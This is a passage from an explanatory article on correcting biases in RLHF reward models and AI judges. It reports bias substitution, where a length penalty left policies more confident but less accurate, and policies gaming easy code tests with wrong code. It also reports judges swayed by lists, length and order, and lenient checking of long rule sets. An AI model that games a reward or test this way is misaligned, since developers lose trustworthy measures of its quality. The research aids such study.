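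Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of damage overcorrection and distinguish two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or it may have removed a real sign of quality, and then no strength works. Developers can find out which cause applies by training policies with the correction at several partial strengths. If none of them improves quality, the correction targets the wrong thing.

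Adaptive methods address the objection by letting the correction vary. Bu, Huo and colleagues proposed one in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), and BIASREDUCER's choice of edits for each new dataset serves a similar purpose. However, Lamparth and colleagues list the 2025 method among five published corrections for which quality fell in at least one test.

AI judges can tell completeness from length in easy cases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers, one complete and one cut off, and they chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time. Some of these judges also preferred expanded answers, so a judge can recognise completeness and still reward length.

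### When removing one bias strengthens another

A policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may learn to raise it another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, and they produced it in a standard training run. They trained the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 using the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama reward model, which Fein and colleagues had found to score hedged answers lower. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each penalty.

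They then tested the policies on questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test without multiple-choice options, and had them output an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of ordinary answers, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
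| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The larger penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended, but the policies were now right on 41% of the TriviaQA questions, while their average stated confidence was 84%. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes. Training without the penalty caused neither, so the penalty must be responsible. The smaller penalty had effects in the same direction, but they were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

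Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty pushes the policy towards confidence because hedging takes words and the reward model scores confident wording highly. This is plausible, but it explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 of which came from lower accuracy. The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell.

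The size of the effect is also uncertain. The accuracy of 0.41 comes from four runs and has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52. All twelve runs used the same small model and the same reward model, and cut answers off at 256 tokens during training. Larger models or other reward models might give different results.

Sycophancy didn't reliably change in these runs, but a penalty on length could favour it. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Reward models also have stranger biases. An audit of the same Skywork-Llama model, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, tested 17 properties and found 10 that the model rewarded but a stronger AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented details.

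### Why tests on fixed pairs miss it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on stored answer pairs. The correction seems to have worked if the model's scores no longer depend on length and it still picks the better answers. But this check doesn't cover the new answers the policy will write, and how those change depends on the model the developer starts from.

Suppose a reward adds 0.5 points for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of extra confidence, and the developer removes the points for length. Suppose also that β is 1 and both properties are normally distributed, so the covariance formula gives the exact shifts. In one starting model, length and confidence are unrelated. In another, longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.8.

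| Starting model | Shift in length, original → corrected reward | Shift in confidence, original → corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | +0.5 → 0 | +0.5 → +0.5 |
| Longer answers hedge more | +0.1 → −0.4 | +0.1 → +0.5 |

In the second model, the reward for length had kept confidence down because longer answers contained more hedging. Removing that reward shortens answers and raises the shift in confidence from 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. The test on stored pairs gives the same result in both cases because neither the pairs nor the reward model has changed.

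Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. They construct four starting models for which every test on the stored answers gives identical results, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. After training with the corrected reward, the first model improves without side effects, the second improves while another bias grows, the third gets worse while another bias grows, and the fourth gets worse through overcorrection alone. Adding more pairs or more kinds of bias to the stored collection doesn't help distinguish the four models.

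Tests on stored pairs can help developers reject poor reward models with little compute, but they can't prove that a correction works. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n worked and 0.61 with the results of PPO.

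To detect substitution, developers must examine answers produced by optimising the reward. They can train a policy, or run best-of-n, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compare the two sets of answers for true quality and for properties they didn't try to correct. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. They prove that this separates the possible outcomes, but only for the properties that developers measure, so a bias nobody thought of can still grow unnoticed. The test also takes much more computation than scoring stored answers, though best-of-n avoids the training.

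None of the 30 published corrections they examined came with all of this evidence. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, including two that they had retested. In another 12, measured answer quality improved, but the papers didn't report enough about other biases. The papers on the remaining 13 never measured the quality of a policy's answers, and confidence in the answers wasn't measured for any of the 30. Some of the corrections may have worked as intended, but the published results aren't enough to identify which.

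### AI raters

The corrections so far all try to repair human comparisons, but developers can instead have a language model compare the answers, which is far cheaper. Soumik's best setup, a mid-sized model with corrections for known biases, cost about a tenth of a cent per judgement. Hosking and colleagues paid their raters £0.60 per pair, hundreds of times as much.

AI raters also have presentation biases. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, used 1,830 cases in which human and AI judgements clearly disagreed to find features of presentation that influence AI judges. The researchers then rewrote answers to change one feature at a time. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of judgements on average, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A professional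 tone reversed 15.4% on average, and jargon 8.3%. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's judgements. A statistical adjustment corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that came from bias, without retraining the judges.

A reversal isn't always a mistake, since a list can make an answer easier to use. A reversal also doesn't show which kind of answer a judge prefers overall. Soumik found that GPT-4o had almost no overall preference between longer and shorter answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones and three other judges preferred longer ones. GPT-4o could still reverse its verdicts often if it sometimes switched to the longer answer and sometimes to the shorter one. Formatting was the largest bias in Soumik's tests, and most judges favoured Markdown over plain prose.

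A developer thinking of replacing people with AI raters needs to know whether the AI raters are more biased. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four AI judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, but this may not be bias, since longer summaries may have covered more. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with people on the same answers. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, and Llama 3.3 chose it 9.9 points more often. Two small models chose it about 2 points less often than people. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. When the order of the answers was swapped, judges kept the same verdict on overall quality in only 70.3% of pairs, and they tended to favour whichever answer came first.

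*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI rater is good enough for a particular task. The test needs only a modest number of human judgements. On ten datasets, some AI raters passed and others didn't, and the wording of the instructions also affected the results. But because the test measures agreement with people, it can't detect a bias that people and AI raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

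### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a written list of requirements that a person or an AI judge checks. For the egg question, it might require a time for soft yolks, a time for hard yolks and no more than 50 words. A rubric makes the developer's priorities explicit, and an answer gets no credit for confidence or flattery unless an item rewards them. But it covers only what its author thought of. A rubric that lists facts to mention also favours longer answers, which can fit more of them, so it needs an item on length or relevance.

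Long rubrics can also make AI judges miss violations that they catch when checking a single rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that encouraged a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep and didn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the answer for breaking a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but flagged no violation when it checked a large set of rules that included this one.

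All the judge models that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, nearly always because they became more lenient. Asking them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. Checking each rule separately would avoid the problem, but a set of 50 rules would then need 50 judgements per answer.

Automatic checks compare an answer with a known result or run the code it contains. They are cheap to run, consistent and unaffected by tone, so they can reward a correct answer that raters would find too blunt. However, they miss any quality they don't test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the easiest tests, the policy learned to write code that was hard to follow and often wrong. Checks are also useful for monitoring a correction aimed at something else. For example, a test with known answers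 revealed the loss of accuracy under the length penalty.

| Signal | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Tone, clarity, taste, what users like | Slow and costly, and raters miss errors |
| AI raters | Large volumes of the same judgements | Their own biases towards lists, length and order |
| Rubrics | Requirements that someone can write down | Cover only the listed items, and AI judges apply long lists leniently |
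| Automatic checks | Mathematics, code, facts with known answers | Don't cover tone, usefulness or anything untested |

### Where people still compare answers

In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues still described RLHF as the primary way to shape behaviour that no program can check. Public sites, including Arena, Prolific's HUMAINE and the French government's compar:IA, still rank chatbots by people's votes.

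Researchers also need human judgements to check whether an AI rater is biased, and both *PRIMEAPE* and *Auditing the Judge* used them this way. This takes far fewer comparisons than training a reward model, so developers can collect them more carefully, for example by giving people more time or hiring specialists. Companies publish little about their data, so it is hard to say how many human comparisons still go into training the largest models. In the Skywork collection from 2024, other models had already supplied more than four-fifths of the labels.
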